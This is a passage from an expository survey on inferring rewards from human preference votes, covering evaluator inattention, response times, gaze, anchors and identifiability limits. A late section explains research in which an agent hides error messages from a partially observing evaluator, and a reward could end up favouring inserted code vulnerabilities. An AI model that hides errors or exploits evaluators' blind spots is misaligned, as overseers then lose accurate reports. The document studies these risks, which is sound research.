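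To fix the level, the developer needs one condition in which the multiplier is known. The natural choice is full attention, where the multiplier is 1 and the log-odds equal the informed difference $\Delta$. If the multiplier can't exceed 1, the largest log-odds in any condition give a lower bound on $\Delta$. Evaluators may not be fully attentive even when more time no longer changes their votes, because they may have run out of things they were willing to check.

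Even without the level, the ratio can show where attention was low. If extra time triples the log-odds for the false citation but doesn't change them for a spelling mistake, the one-minute votes understated how much the citation matters relative to the spelling mistake. A ratio of 1 is less informative, because evaluators may have noticed the whole difference in the first minute or may be unable to find it.

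Giving evaluators more time can also reveal more about order-followers. Goldin and Reck call something that changes how easily people are swayed, but not what they prefer, a "decision quality instrument", and give time pressure as an example. Suppose that with more time, A's share falls from 80% to 75% when it comes first and rises from 50% to 55% when it comes second. Order-followers have then fallen from 30% to 20% of evaluators. The 10% who stopped following the order split evenly between always choosing A and always choosing B, whereas 71% of the evaluators who were consistent all along chose A. If the remaining order-followers are also evenly divided, 65% of all evaluators prefer A.

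This calculation requires that more time never makes anyone more susceptible to order. More time must also not change preferences, which a developer can partly test. Goldin and Reck suggest checking whether the instrument, here extra time, changes choices in a setting with no framing effect to remove. Evaluators could compare pairs that differ only in something obvious, such as tone. If their choices shift with more time, time is probably changing what they value, perhaps because a joke that was charming at first becomes irritating.

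A time limit can also change how people direct their attention. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online chess moves to compare how much thinking longer about a move helped with how much having less time later hurt. Highly skilled players balanced the two, while less skilled players spent too long on their moves. Having less time led players to depart from the best use of their attention. An evaluator in a hurry might spend the whole minute on the opening paragraph, and no single multiplier would then describe the effect on both style and accuracy.

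Higher pay raises similar problems. A larger flat fee gives evaluators no direct reason to read further, so the developer has to pay for good judgements, which requires defining them. A bonus for agreeing with the majority can change evaluators' goal as well as their effort, because an evaluator who finds the false citation may still vote for A, expecting others to miss it.

People may also misjudge how much effort a bonus justifies. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) varied the reward for accuracy and measured how much participants would pay to make the task easier. Participants would pay more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly understood how much effort attention took them. Experience and feedback did not necessarily correct the mistake.

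### Comparisons with known answers

A developer who knows which answer is accurate can pay evaluators for correct verdicts. If the evaluators care about the money, their goal is known, and their mistakes are evidence about attention. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, prove that a pattern of mistakes is consistent with people weighing the benefit of information against some cost exactly when it meets two conditions. The result doesn't assume any particular form for that cost.

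One condition, "no improving action switches", requires people to make the best use of whatever they have learned. Suppose a developer plants an error in one answer from each of 100 pairs, and the more polished answer has the error in 70 of them. Evaluators choose the polished answer in 24 of the 30 pairs where it is accurate and in 42 of the 70 where it isn't. They are right 52 times, but would have been right 70 times if they had always picked the plainer answer.

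Evaluators who wanted only to be accurate, and knew how often polished answers were wrong, would not choose this way however little they checked, so inattention alone can't explain the pattern. They must either care about polish for its own sake or misjudge how often it misleads. The condition therefore tests the assumption in Xing's formula that evaluators are pursuing the developer's criterion.

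The other condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares tasks with different rewards. Suppose evaluators are right 70% of the time when a correct verdict earns $1 and 60% of the time when it earns $3. They expect to earn $2.50 from one task of each kind. If they had swapped how carefully they read the two pairs, they would have expected $2.70 for the same total effort. No cost of attention can explain this choice. In simple tasks with two equally likely answers and a single reward for being right, the condition requires only that accuracy not fall as the reward rises.

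*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) reports laboratory tests of the theory. According to a 2017 draft, participants saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and had to decide, for example, whether 49 or 51 were red. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time. A correct answer earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. 81% of participants showed no significant violation of either condition.

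Accuracy rose only from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. If information had a constant unit cost, as in Matějka and McKay's version of the theory, the log-odds of a correct answer would be proportional to the reward. The highest reward was 19 times the lowest, so the log-odds should have risen from 0.7 to more than 13, making mistakes almost impossible, but they rose only to 1.1. Averaging over people with very different costs can explain part of the shortfall, but many individuals also responded less strongly than this version predicts.

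A developer therefore can't assume that doubling a bonus doubles the attention multiplier. The finding also weakens Kristensen and Zhu's proposed method of using a known change in value to measure the cost of information, because that method requires the unit cost to stay the same.

Another experiment showed how known answers can distinguish learning from taste. In one task, participants chose between a safe option and a slightly risky one. Another task added a third option that made it more worthwhile to count the balls. On screens where the risky option was the best choice, adding the third option raised the risky option's share of choices from 28% to 56%. On screens where the risky option was worse than the safe one, its share rose only from 5% to 7%. The third option had therefore made participants better informed rather than fonder of risk. Someone who saw only the choices, and not the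 number of red balls, could not have known which of these had happened.

Testing evaluators on items with known answers shows how well they judge those items under the reward offered. The result applies to open-ended comparisons only if evaluators pay similar attention to both. Dean and Neligh found that people confused similar numbers of balls more often than very different ones, contrary to the simplest version of the theory. A test set full of invented articles could therefore overstate how well evaluators spot a real article that doesn't quite support the claim.

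The frequency of errors matters too. When participants knew that one answer was correct 85% of the time, they chose it on 51% of the screens where it was wrong, compared with 29% when both answers were equally likely. If half the test items contain a planted error but only one in ten ordinary answers contains an error, evaluators may check the test items more carefully. They may also work out which items are tests and save their effort for those. Planting errors at a realistic rate, among items that look like the rest, reduces both problems but requires many more items.

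### Pointing out possible flaws

The most direct way to get full attention is to tell evaluators what they might have missed. As the earlier example showed, pointing out an error to everyone can separate evaluators who overlooked it from those who didn't mind it. A developer could add a short note under each citation in the coffee answers, saying whether the article exists. If B's share then rose from 57% to 95%, the log-odds would rise from 0.3 to about 3. Assuming everyone reads and believes the notes, and the notes don't change how much they care about citations, the informed difference is about 3 and the original multiplier was about 0.1.

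This estimate of the informed difference may be too low if some evaluators ignore the notes, or too high if evaluators infer from the notes that the developer cares about citations. The checklist experiment by Hosking and colleagues had the same ambiguity, since people may have learned from the list what to penalise.

Changing the wording but not the facts can test for this. One group might read "No article with this title was found", and another "This answer contains a serious fabrication". Suppose 88% of the first group and 95% of the second choose B. The informed difference would then be 2.0 with the first wording and 2.9 with the second, giving an original multiplier of 0.15 or 0.10 respectively. Equal shares would be reassuring, although both notes could still draw too much attention to citations. Adding a similar note about something trivial, such as the number of commas, would show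 whether evaluators penalise anything the developer mentions.

AI-written critiques can cover many more kinds of error than a citation check, but they can persuade as well as inform. After training on human feedback, the model in the study by Wen and colleagues persuaded evaluators in most of the cases where it argued for the wrong answer. A model with the same skill could write a convincing critique of a sound answer. A developer can measure this effect by attaching false critiques to some answers and counting how many votes change as a result. If evaluators believe false critiques as often as true ones, their votes depend on the critic's claims rather than on anything they have verified.

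Even a critic that makes only true claims can lead evaluators away from the choice they would make if fully informed. Suppose both coffee answers cite an invented article and are otherwise equally good. Evaluators who notice neither fake citation will split evenly, as fully informed evaluators would. If the critic finds only the one in A, nearly everyone will choose B. Checking both answers for the same kinds of error lowers this risk, but the critic may still miss more errors in one answer if they are harder to find there.

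Goldin and Reck count a warning about a bias as a possible decision quality instrument, provided it doesn't change what people prefer. They also note that if everyone chooses consistently in one condition, the choices in that condition reveal the whole population's preferences. But the choices have to be consistent across the right kind of change. For example, a critique might stop the order of the answers from affecting any evaluator's choice, yet omit an error that both answers contain.

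The same approach can help explain the verdicts of AI judges. In the study by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with the correct ranking 63% of the time when given a short prompt, and more often when given a longer one. To find out why the longer prompt helped, a developer could add the verified facts to the short one. If agreement rose to nearly 100%, the judge had mostly missed the errors before. If it stayed near 63%, the judge was either ignoring the added facts or giving accuracy little weight. Asking it to list the errors in each answer would show which explanation was right.

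## What do response times, gaze and repeated labels add?

A developer can also record more than the vote without changing the labelling task. A website can time each choice almost for free, and an eye tracker can record where the evaluator looks. An evaluator can also judge the same pair twice or rate single responses. A second measurement helps separate attention from value only if inattention affects it differently from how it affects the vote.

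### Preferences from response times

People usually take longer over close choices. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* estimated how much people discount future money, first from their choices and then from their response times alone. The two estimates were nearly identical.

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use this regularity in place of an assumption about noise. Suppose 57% of evaluators think B is better by 0.5 and 43% think A is better by 2. B wins the vote, but A is better by 0.575 on average. The Bradley–Terry model rules this case out by assuming that the noise is symmetric, an assumption the votes can't confirm.

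Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume instead that the bigger the difference a person perceives at the moment of choice, in either direction, the faster they choose. In the example, A's supporters would then vote quickly. Write $p$ for the share choosing B, and $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ for the proportions of A's and B's votes that arrive within time $t$. The 2018 working paper proves that B is at least as good as A on average if

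$$F_A(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_B(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

In other words, B must be level or ahead at every deadline. Here are two ways in which 100 votes could arrive:

| Votes cast within | First case: B | First case: A | Second case: B | Second case: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 minutes | 32 | 20 | 20 | 33 |
| 5 minutes | 48 | 35 | 42 | 40 |
| No limit | 57 | 43 | 57 | 43 |

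If B also leads at every deadline in between, we can conclude in the first case that B is better. We can't draw a conclusion in the second case, because A's early lead could come from a minority with strong views.

To see why the condition works, write $D$ for the difference an evaluator perceives in B's favour. Everyone who votes within a given time perceives a difference of at least some size $c$. If B leads at every deadline, then for every $c$ at least as many evaluators favour B by $c$ or more as favour A by that much. The average difference is

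$$E[D]=\int_0^\infty \big[P(D\ge c)-P(D\le -c)\big]\,dc,$$

so it can't be negative. We don't need to know how quickly response times fall as $D$ grows, as long as the relationship is the same for everyone.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can rank two answers that nobody has compared. Suppose C beats A with 60% of the votes and beats B with 80%. For each pair, the working paper takes the time by which a fraction $(1-p)/p$ of C's votes have arrived, where $p$ is C's share. That fraction is two-thirds against A and a quarter against B. Because the noise is symmetric, a vote cast at that time reflects a perceived difference of exactly twice the average, so a longer time means a smaller average difference. If the times are 50 seconds against A and 30 against B, the average difference between C and A is smaller than that between C and B, so A is better than B.

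These results concern the difference in value that people perceive, and they assume that the noise averages out to zero. A false citation that everyone misses doesn't average out, because it raises A's perceived value in every vote. Inferring preferences from response times then correctly shows that evaluators prefer the answer with the invented article.

### An easy comparison or a skipped one

A vote after three seconds may mean that one answer was obviously better, or that the evaluator barely looked. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology, shows when response times can tell these apart. Evidence in favour of B builds up at an average rate $d$, with random ups and downs, and the evaluator votes as soon as it reaches a threshold $a$ for B or $-a$ for A. Then

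$$\text{log-odds of choosing B} = 2ad, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a\tanh(ad)}{d}.$$

Without the times, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The table applies it to the coffee answers, with time in units of five minutes converted to minutes and seconds:

| Evaluators | Rate $d$ | Threshold $a$ | Share choosing B | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large difference, full attention | 1.5 | 1 | 95% | 3 minutes |
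| Answers almost equal, full attention | 0.15 | 1 | 57% | 5 minutes |
| Large difference, but they stop almost at once | 1.5 | 0.1 | 57% | 3 seconds |
| Large difference, but they take in a tenth of it | 0.15 | 1 | 57% | 5 minutes |

We can detect the hasty evaluators in the third row from their response times. If we score a vote for B as 1 and a vote for A as −1, the average vote divided by the average time equals $d/a$, while the log-odds give $ad$. Their product is $d^2$, which lets us recover the rate of 1.5 that haste had obscured. Here the threshold $a$ acts as the attention multiplier, and response times let us separate it from value.

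The last row matches the second exactly. Evaluators who read slowly and carefully but never look up the citation gather little evidence for B, however long they take. Their rate $d$ is again a product of attention and value. Response times therefore reveal evaluators who stop too soon, but not those who attend to the wrong information.

Even haste is hard to recognise from one vote per pair, because it takes many votes on the same pair to see that decisions were both quick and evenly split. Response times also include reading time, so a long answer delays the vote whatever the evaluator thinks of it.

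### How much a response time tells

Xing measured the information in response times using an earlier experiment in which the true difference was known. In each of 31,854 trials, one of 25 people chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The differences ranged from zero to three steps in either direction. A one-step difference raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive person, who would choose correctly about 61% of the time, and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, who would do so about 94% of the time. This sixfold range on the same simple task makes it unlikely that one multiplier fits all evaluators.

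A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed difference (its direction and size), but only 0.0001 bits about size alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about size, far more than the choice did but still little, since identifying one of four sizes can take up to two bits. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference.

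Xing argues that response times let a developer distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that evaluators failed to notice. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because its large differences were visible and people responded faster because they saw them. People would probably respond to an unnoticed large difference as slowly as they do to a near-tie, as in the last row of the table.

### Results in preference learning

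Several recent papers add response times to preference learning, and most of the gains they report come from simulations. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), fitted the drift-diffusion model to people in three datasets of real choices. They then simulated a system that questions each person to find their favourite option. The system consistently made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. The benefit came mainly from choices where people had strong preferences, and the paper warns that response times may be unreliable when crowdworkers' focus varies.

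Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, explain why response times help most when preferences are strong. The better option wins 99.3% of the time at a log-odds of 5 and almost always at a log-odds of 10, so votes barely distinguish the two, but the mean decision time halves. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the error from votes alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward, and that using response times removes this exponential growth. Their test on image preferences used real images, but they simulated both the votes and the times using an existing reward model and the drift-diffusion formula.

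Response times may also help when evaluators disagree. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that choices and times together identify a group's average preference, even if each person is anonymous and votes only once. Their method gives quick votes more weight, which corrects the earlier problem of a majority with mild preferences outvoting a minority with strong ones. On simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later payments, it came close to a version given the true threshold, while the method using only choices stayed biased however much data it had.

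The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, although Echenique and colleagues also discuss adjustments for when they don't. Without those adjustments, a hasty evaluator would badly distort the results. If the method used the threshold of the careful evaluators in the table, it would give a vote after three seconds more than 100 times the weight of a vote after three minutes, so a vote cast without comparing the options would count as a strong preference.

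*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a model that has to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples. Sun, Xu and Wei prove that the model can fail with votes alone, even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times fixes this. The proof of failure covers a transformer with a single simplified layer. The failure is due to the model, since ordinary logistic regression could recover the person's weights from enough votes under the same assumptions.

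The evidence from real comparisons of AI responses is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* uses response times only to rank each annotator's comparisons by strength of preference, so it doesn't matter if some annotators are generally slower. With simulated times, it needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model. With the times recorded in MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons, it performed poorly. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which may have obscured any link between response time and preference strength.

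Agreement between MultiPref's annotators worked better as a measure of preference strength. Using it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. But annotators can also agree because they all missed the same error, and the method would treat that shared mistake as a strong preference.

### Gaze

Eye tracking seems closer to a direct measure of attention. In Xing's analysis, each extra second people spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a one-step improvement in the bar. Looking longer may have led people to choose the bar, or they may have looked longer at the bar they were already about to choose. Observational data can't separate these explanations.

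*Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) proposes rewards for language models based on gaze. For text, gaze data are most informative when they show that an evaluator never looked at one of the answers. Such an evaluator can't have considered that answer, so counting these cases would give the share $q$ needed for the bounds on attentive preferences. An evaluator who looked at the citation for ten seconds may have been wondering whether it was real or thinking about something else. Either way, they couldn't have discovered from the screen that the article doesn't exist. A record of whether they searched for it would be cheaper to collect and more informative, though it still wouldn't show what they concluded from the results.

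### Asking the same evaluator again

Asking each evaluator twice can show whether a 57% majority comes from firm disagreement or from wavering. If preferences are firm, everyone repeats their choice. If everyone wavers, choosing the majority option with 57% probability each time, only about 51% repeat their choice ($0.57^2+0.43^2$), provided they don't remember the pair.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, far below the 94% reported for the researchers in *SciArena*. Leaving ties aside, we would see 68% if people chose their usual favourite 80% of the time, but also if they had firm preferences in 36% of the comparisons and flipped a coin in the rest.

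An evaluator who never checks citations will choose the fluent answer both times when shown the same pair twice, so consistent labels don't show that the evaluator noticed everything. To learn more than the product of attention and value, a developer has to change something between the two choices and record who made each one.

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, discuss what such records can do when each person's consideration set stays the same. One approach uses only people who switch. Suppose each evaluator sees the coffee answers twice, once with the original A and once with a clearer version, and clarity adds 1 to A's log-odds. Evaluators who read only A choose it both times. Anyone who chooses A once and B once must have considered both, and the odds that they chose A when it was clearer are

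$$\frac{P(\text{A when clearer, B otherwise})}{P(\text{B when clearer, A otherwise})}=e^{1}\approx 2.7.$$

The consideration set cancels from the ratio of evaluators who switch from B to A to those who switch from A to B, because the same person with the same set could have switched in either direction. If 40% of evaluators read only A and the rest are evenly split on the original pair, making A clearer raises its share from 70% to 84% when the true value of clarity is 1 in log-odds. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those shares would estimate that value at 0.8, but the log of the switchers' ratio gives the correct value of 1.

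The method recovers the value of the change but not A's original lead, which also cancels out. It fails if making A clearer leads some evaluators to stop reading before they reach B, because their consideration sets then change. An evaluator's consideration set can also be stable even if they read both answers without checking the sources.

Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Choice Data*, allow people to differ in both taste and cognition. They prove that both can be recovered from the joint distribution of the same people's choices across suitable menus. Unlike separate vote shares, this distribution shows which choices go together.

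Suppose 80% of evaluators reject an answer when a note points out its false citation, and 50% reject each of two similar answers without a note. In all three pairs, anyone who misses the error or doesn't mind it prefers the faulty answer. If half of the evaluators, all of whom mind the error, always check and the rest never do, 50% will reject both unmarked answers. If everyone who minds the error checks five times in eight, independently each time, only 31% will reject both. The vote shares for each pair are the same in both cases, so a developer without a record of who cast each vote couldn't tell them apart. The marked pair lets the developer separate not minding the error from not noticing it, but only if evaluators mind all three errors equally.

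Most labelling datasets can't support this kind of analysis. Echenique and colleagues write that large datasets are often anonymous or have too few comparisons per person, and *ResponseRank* notes that large-scale training typically uses each comparison only once. MultiPref is better than most because it has identifiers for 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per comparison. But those annotations measure disagreement between workers. To learn how often one worker changes their answer, a developer would need to plan for the same worker to see the same comparison more than once.

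### Absolute ratings as anchors

Evaluators can also rate responses one at a time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use such ratings to fix quantities that comparisons leave open. In their model, the value people place on a response follows a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, so that a response can be divisive as well as good or bad. The probability of choosing B over A is

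$$P(B \succ A)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_B-r_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. As in the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons leave a constant and the overall scale open, so they can't identify both the means and the standard deviations.

Two anchor questions can. Suppose evaluators say whether each response is at least acceptable, meaning that its value is above a threshold $\tau_1$, and whether it is excellent, meaning above a higher threshold $\tau_2$. If the shares saying yes are $q_1$ and $q_2$, then

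$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad r=\tau_1+s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1).$$

If the thresholds are 0 and 2, an answer that 84% find acceptable and 16% find excellent has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that 69% find acceptable and 31% find excellent also has a mean of 1, but its standard deviation is 2. A direct comparison would split the votes evenly between them, so it wouldn't show that the second is more divisive.

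Anchors could also put responses to different prompts on a common scale. If "acceptable" means the same for a poem as for medical advice, the ratings supply the constant that comparisons within each prompt do not determine. But evaluators may well apply different standards to the two, in which case the thresholds differ between prompts.

Anchors don't help if raters overlook the same flaw when rating an answer as when comparing it with another. Fang and colleagues define both the ratings and the comparisons in terms of the same perceived value, so a false citation that nobody notices raises answer A's rating as well as its share of the votes. The error is subtler when only some raters notice the citation. Suppose half notice it and find A unacceptable, while 84% of the others find A acceptable and 16% find it excellent. Then 42% of all raters will call A acceptable and 8% excellent. The formulas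 give a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7, which describes a mediocre answer that divides opinion, although fully informed raters would all have found it unacceptable.

In their experiments, Fang and colleagues derived the anchors from the scores of existing reward models or from judges' ratings of several qualities. Anchors improved results on four datasets of divided preferences, but a reward model trained on ordinary votes can miss what those voters missed. A rater who looks up every source before answering would provide a more useful anchor for accuracy. Those ratings would measure a different quantity from the quick comparisons, so the developer could no longer use the formulas to combine the two. The difference between them would estimate what the quick comparisons missed.

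## What can no set of comparisons recover?

Even a rater who looks up every source can judge only what the sources show. Suppose each response has a visible quality $v$, such as clarity, and a hidden quality $h$ that evaluators never notice, however much time, money or help they get. The informed reward is $v+2h$, and a developer wants to rank two responses:

| Response | $v$ | $h$ | Informed reward | Reward learned from votes |
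|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Evaluators would choose the first response 73% of the time if they were fully informed, but they see only $v$ and choose the second 73% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices therefore ranks the two responses in the wrong order, even with unlimited votes.

### Features nobody notices

The votes would be the same if the informed reward were $v+wh$ for any weight $w$. The first response is better if $w$ is above 1 and the second is better if it is below 1, so the votes can't determine which response is better, or even whether $h$ is good or bad. Extra time doesn't help, because the attention multiplier for $h$ is zero in every condition. The search method of Abaluck and colleagues also fails, because changing $h$ doesn't change any votes and the ratio the method uses becomes zero divided by zero.

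A single case in which an evaluator notices a feature can be enough to identify the weight they put on it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives an example in which an evaluator scores blocks of code based on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One of four blocks contains a vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't detect, so any weight on vulnerabilities fits the scores, including a positive weight that would reward a coding agent for creating them. If a fifth block looks the same to the evaluator as one of the first four, except for a vulnerability they do detect, the difference between those two blocks' scores is the weight.

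The developer has to know which vulnerability the evaluator noticed. Someone who knew only that each block had one would see identical features with different scores, so an ordinary least-squares fit would give vulnerabilities half their true weight.

The weight on a feature is unrecoverable only if nobody notices the feature in any comparison. This can happen when a flaw shows up only later, as when advice harms readers after several years. It can also happen when nobody has thought to look for the flaw, because a developer can't plant errors or write warning notes for a problem that nobody has identified.

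### Many rewards for the same behaviour

So far we have assumed that evaluators choose whatever looks better to them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward combined with a "planner", a procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

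For example, an evaluator who chooses B in the coffee comparison could fit any of these descriptions:

| What the evaluator values | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Good answers | They pick the answer they value most |
| Bad answers | They pick the answer they value least |
| Nothing | They follow a fixed rule that selects B |
| The act of choosing B | They do what they value most |

The first description seems the most sensible, but it is not clearly the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. The second description is about as short as the first, since it only reverses the sign of the reward and the planner. The last two require little more than a record of the behaviour.

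A realistic account of a person would probably take a longer program, because it has to specify their biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to include the fact that the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is mostly qualitative, and the whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic account has the shortest code.

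Choosing the wrong reward can make an AI system perform much worse than the best policy. Whatever the system does, there is some reward that fits the person's behaviour under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

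Economists get their results by making such assumptions. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that people pick their favourite among the options they consider. People with the opposite preferences who picked their least favourite from the same consideration sets would make the same choices, so assuming that people pick their least favourite would reverse every inferred preference. Xing's formula gives the same log-odds if the attention multiplier and the informed difference both change sign, so requiring a non-negative multiplier rules out the reversed reward. No set of votes can test either assumption, though few people would dispute them for evaluators who are trying to follow instructions.

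Data can contradict some of the other assumptions. For example, majorities that form a cycle would rule out a shared ranking with no default tendencies. But an assumption can pass a test and still be false, since evaluators who never read the second response can react to equal improvements just as fully attentive ones do.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

An AI agent that installs software may run hundreds of commands, while the evaluator sees only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study comparisons of this kind. Write $B(s\mid o)$ for the probability that an evaluator who sees the log $o$ gives to the full sequence of events $s$, and $G(s)$ for the value of that sequence. With the scale of the noise fixed, the log-odds of choosing log $o$ over log $o'$ are

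$$\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)\;-\;\sum_s B(s\mid o')\,G(s).$$

Evaluators therefore compare expected values, and their beliefs determine which events each expected value averages over. Lang and colleagues prove that even if the developer knows those beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons, some ambiguity in $G$ can remain beyond the usual free constant. The comparisons cannot detect any change to the rewards that leaves the expected value of every log the same.

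In one of their examples, an agent can hide error messages while it installs a package. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hid them. Suppose an evaluator who sees this log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid error messages, and the comparisons give the log a value of 5. Both kinds of success could be worth 5, but an ordinary success could also be worth 4 and a success with hidden errors 14, since $0.9\times4+0.1\times14=5$. A developer who adopted the second set of values would train the agent to hide errors.

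The ambiguity disappears in another example, where the agent can choose between a short log and a detailed one. In this example, the value of a sequence is assumed to be the sum of the values of its steps. The only change to the sequences' values that would leave the evaluator's choices the same would produce values that can't be written as such a sum. The comparisons therefore resolve the ambiguity only when combined with this assumption about the form of the reward.

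Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four simulated cases. The standard method failed to find the best behaviour in all four, while a method that was given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, because real evaluators don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of commands. They prove that a developer can recover the values without knowing the evaluator's exact beliefs, by using a broader model that can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. The broader model must itself leave no ambiguity, which is harder to achieve because it allows more possibilities. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model. *Preference-Based Reward Learning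 under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) adds that the benefit of including beliefs depends on how accurately the developer estimates them.

Evaluators also have beliefs about the AI system itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who prefers the cliff road may care a lot about speed or believe that the car drives well. In the paper's human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

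Beliefs can affect votes on text in the same way. In the example with $v$ and $h$, suppose evaluators can't see $h$ but expect it to be half a unit higher for each extra unit of $v$. Their votes will give $v$ a weight of 2: 1 for $v$ itself and 1 for what they infer about $h$. The votes would look the same if they valued $v$ twice as much and didn't care about $h$.

### Rejecting an answer or never considering it

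Even when choices show the patterns that economists associate with limited attention, other explanations may fit equally well. The equivalence between rational inattention and random utility was one example. In *Limited attention and models of choice*, Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) prove similar results for several models in which people always choose the same option from the same menu.

One of these models is shortlisting, in which a person eliminates some options by one criterion and then picks the best of the rest by another. Suppose answers B and C give the same advice about how much coffee is safe, but C adds a warning. A third answer, A, gives different advice. An evaluator makes these choices:

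| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | A |
| A and B | B |
| A and C | A |
| B and C | C |

A shortlisting evaluator might first reject any answer that has a safer version available, then choose the clearest of those left. Suppose C is a safer version of B, and B is the clearest answer, followed by A and then C. This evaluator will choose B over A, A over C, C over B, and A when all three are available. An evaluator who prefers B to A and A to C will make the same choices if they never consider B when C is available because C takes less effort to assess.

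Carpentiere and Petralia prove that shortlisting can explain exactly the same patterns of choices as a model in which people consider only the options that take the least effort. They add that, for any such pattern, some ranking fits both models. In the example, that ranking is B, A, C.

A developer still has to decide what the ranking means for B and C. If the evaluator overlooked B, the informed reward should put B ahead of C. If they considered B and rejected it for lacking a warning, it should put C ahead. The choices alone can't show which happened, though a record of whether the evaluator opened B could help.

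Limited attention is especially hard to test for when there are few options. Carpentiere and Petralia note that the model of Masatlioglu and colleagues can explain any pattern of choices among three options, and 324 of the 864 essentially different patterns among four. A good fit with so few options is therefore weak evidence that people overlooked any of them.

### Preferences that form during the task

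All these methods assume that there is an informed reward to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In the second case, what an evaluator would prefer if they noticed everything may depend on how the question is asked.

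Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once in PRISM, the dataset that contains the question about the South African president. In 20% of 683 pairs of these exchanges, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model. That person may have seen the answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

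In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests that meant the same thing but used different words. In about 17% of pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

Inattention could explain some of this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, but passing a check doesn't show that someone read every later item carefully. Scores out of 100 may also be less stable than choices between two responses, and the researchers accept that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct than answering an abstract question.

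Less consistent raters may also judge systematically differently from more consistent ones. In PluriHarms, less consistent raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern could come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

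Asking for a preference can change it. Wu cites studies in which experimenters secretly swapped people's choices. In one study, the swapped preferences carried over into later choices between faces, and in another, into voting intentions.

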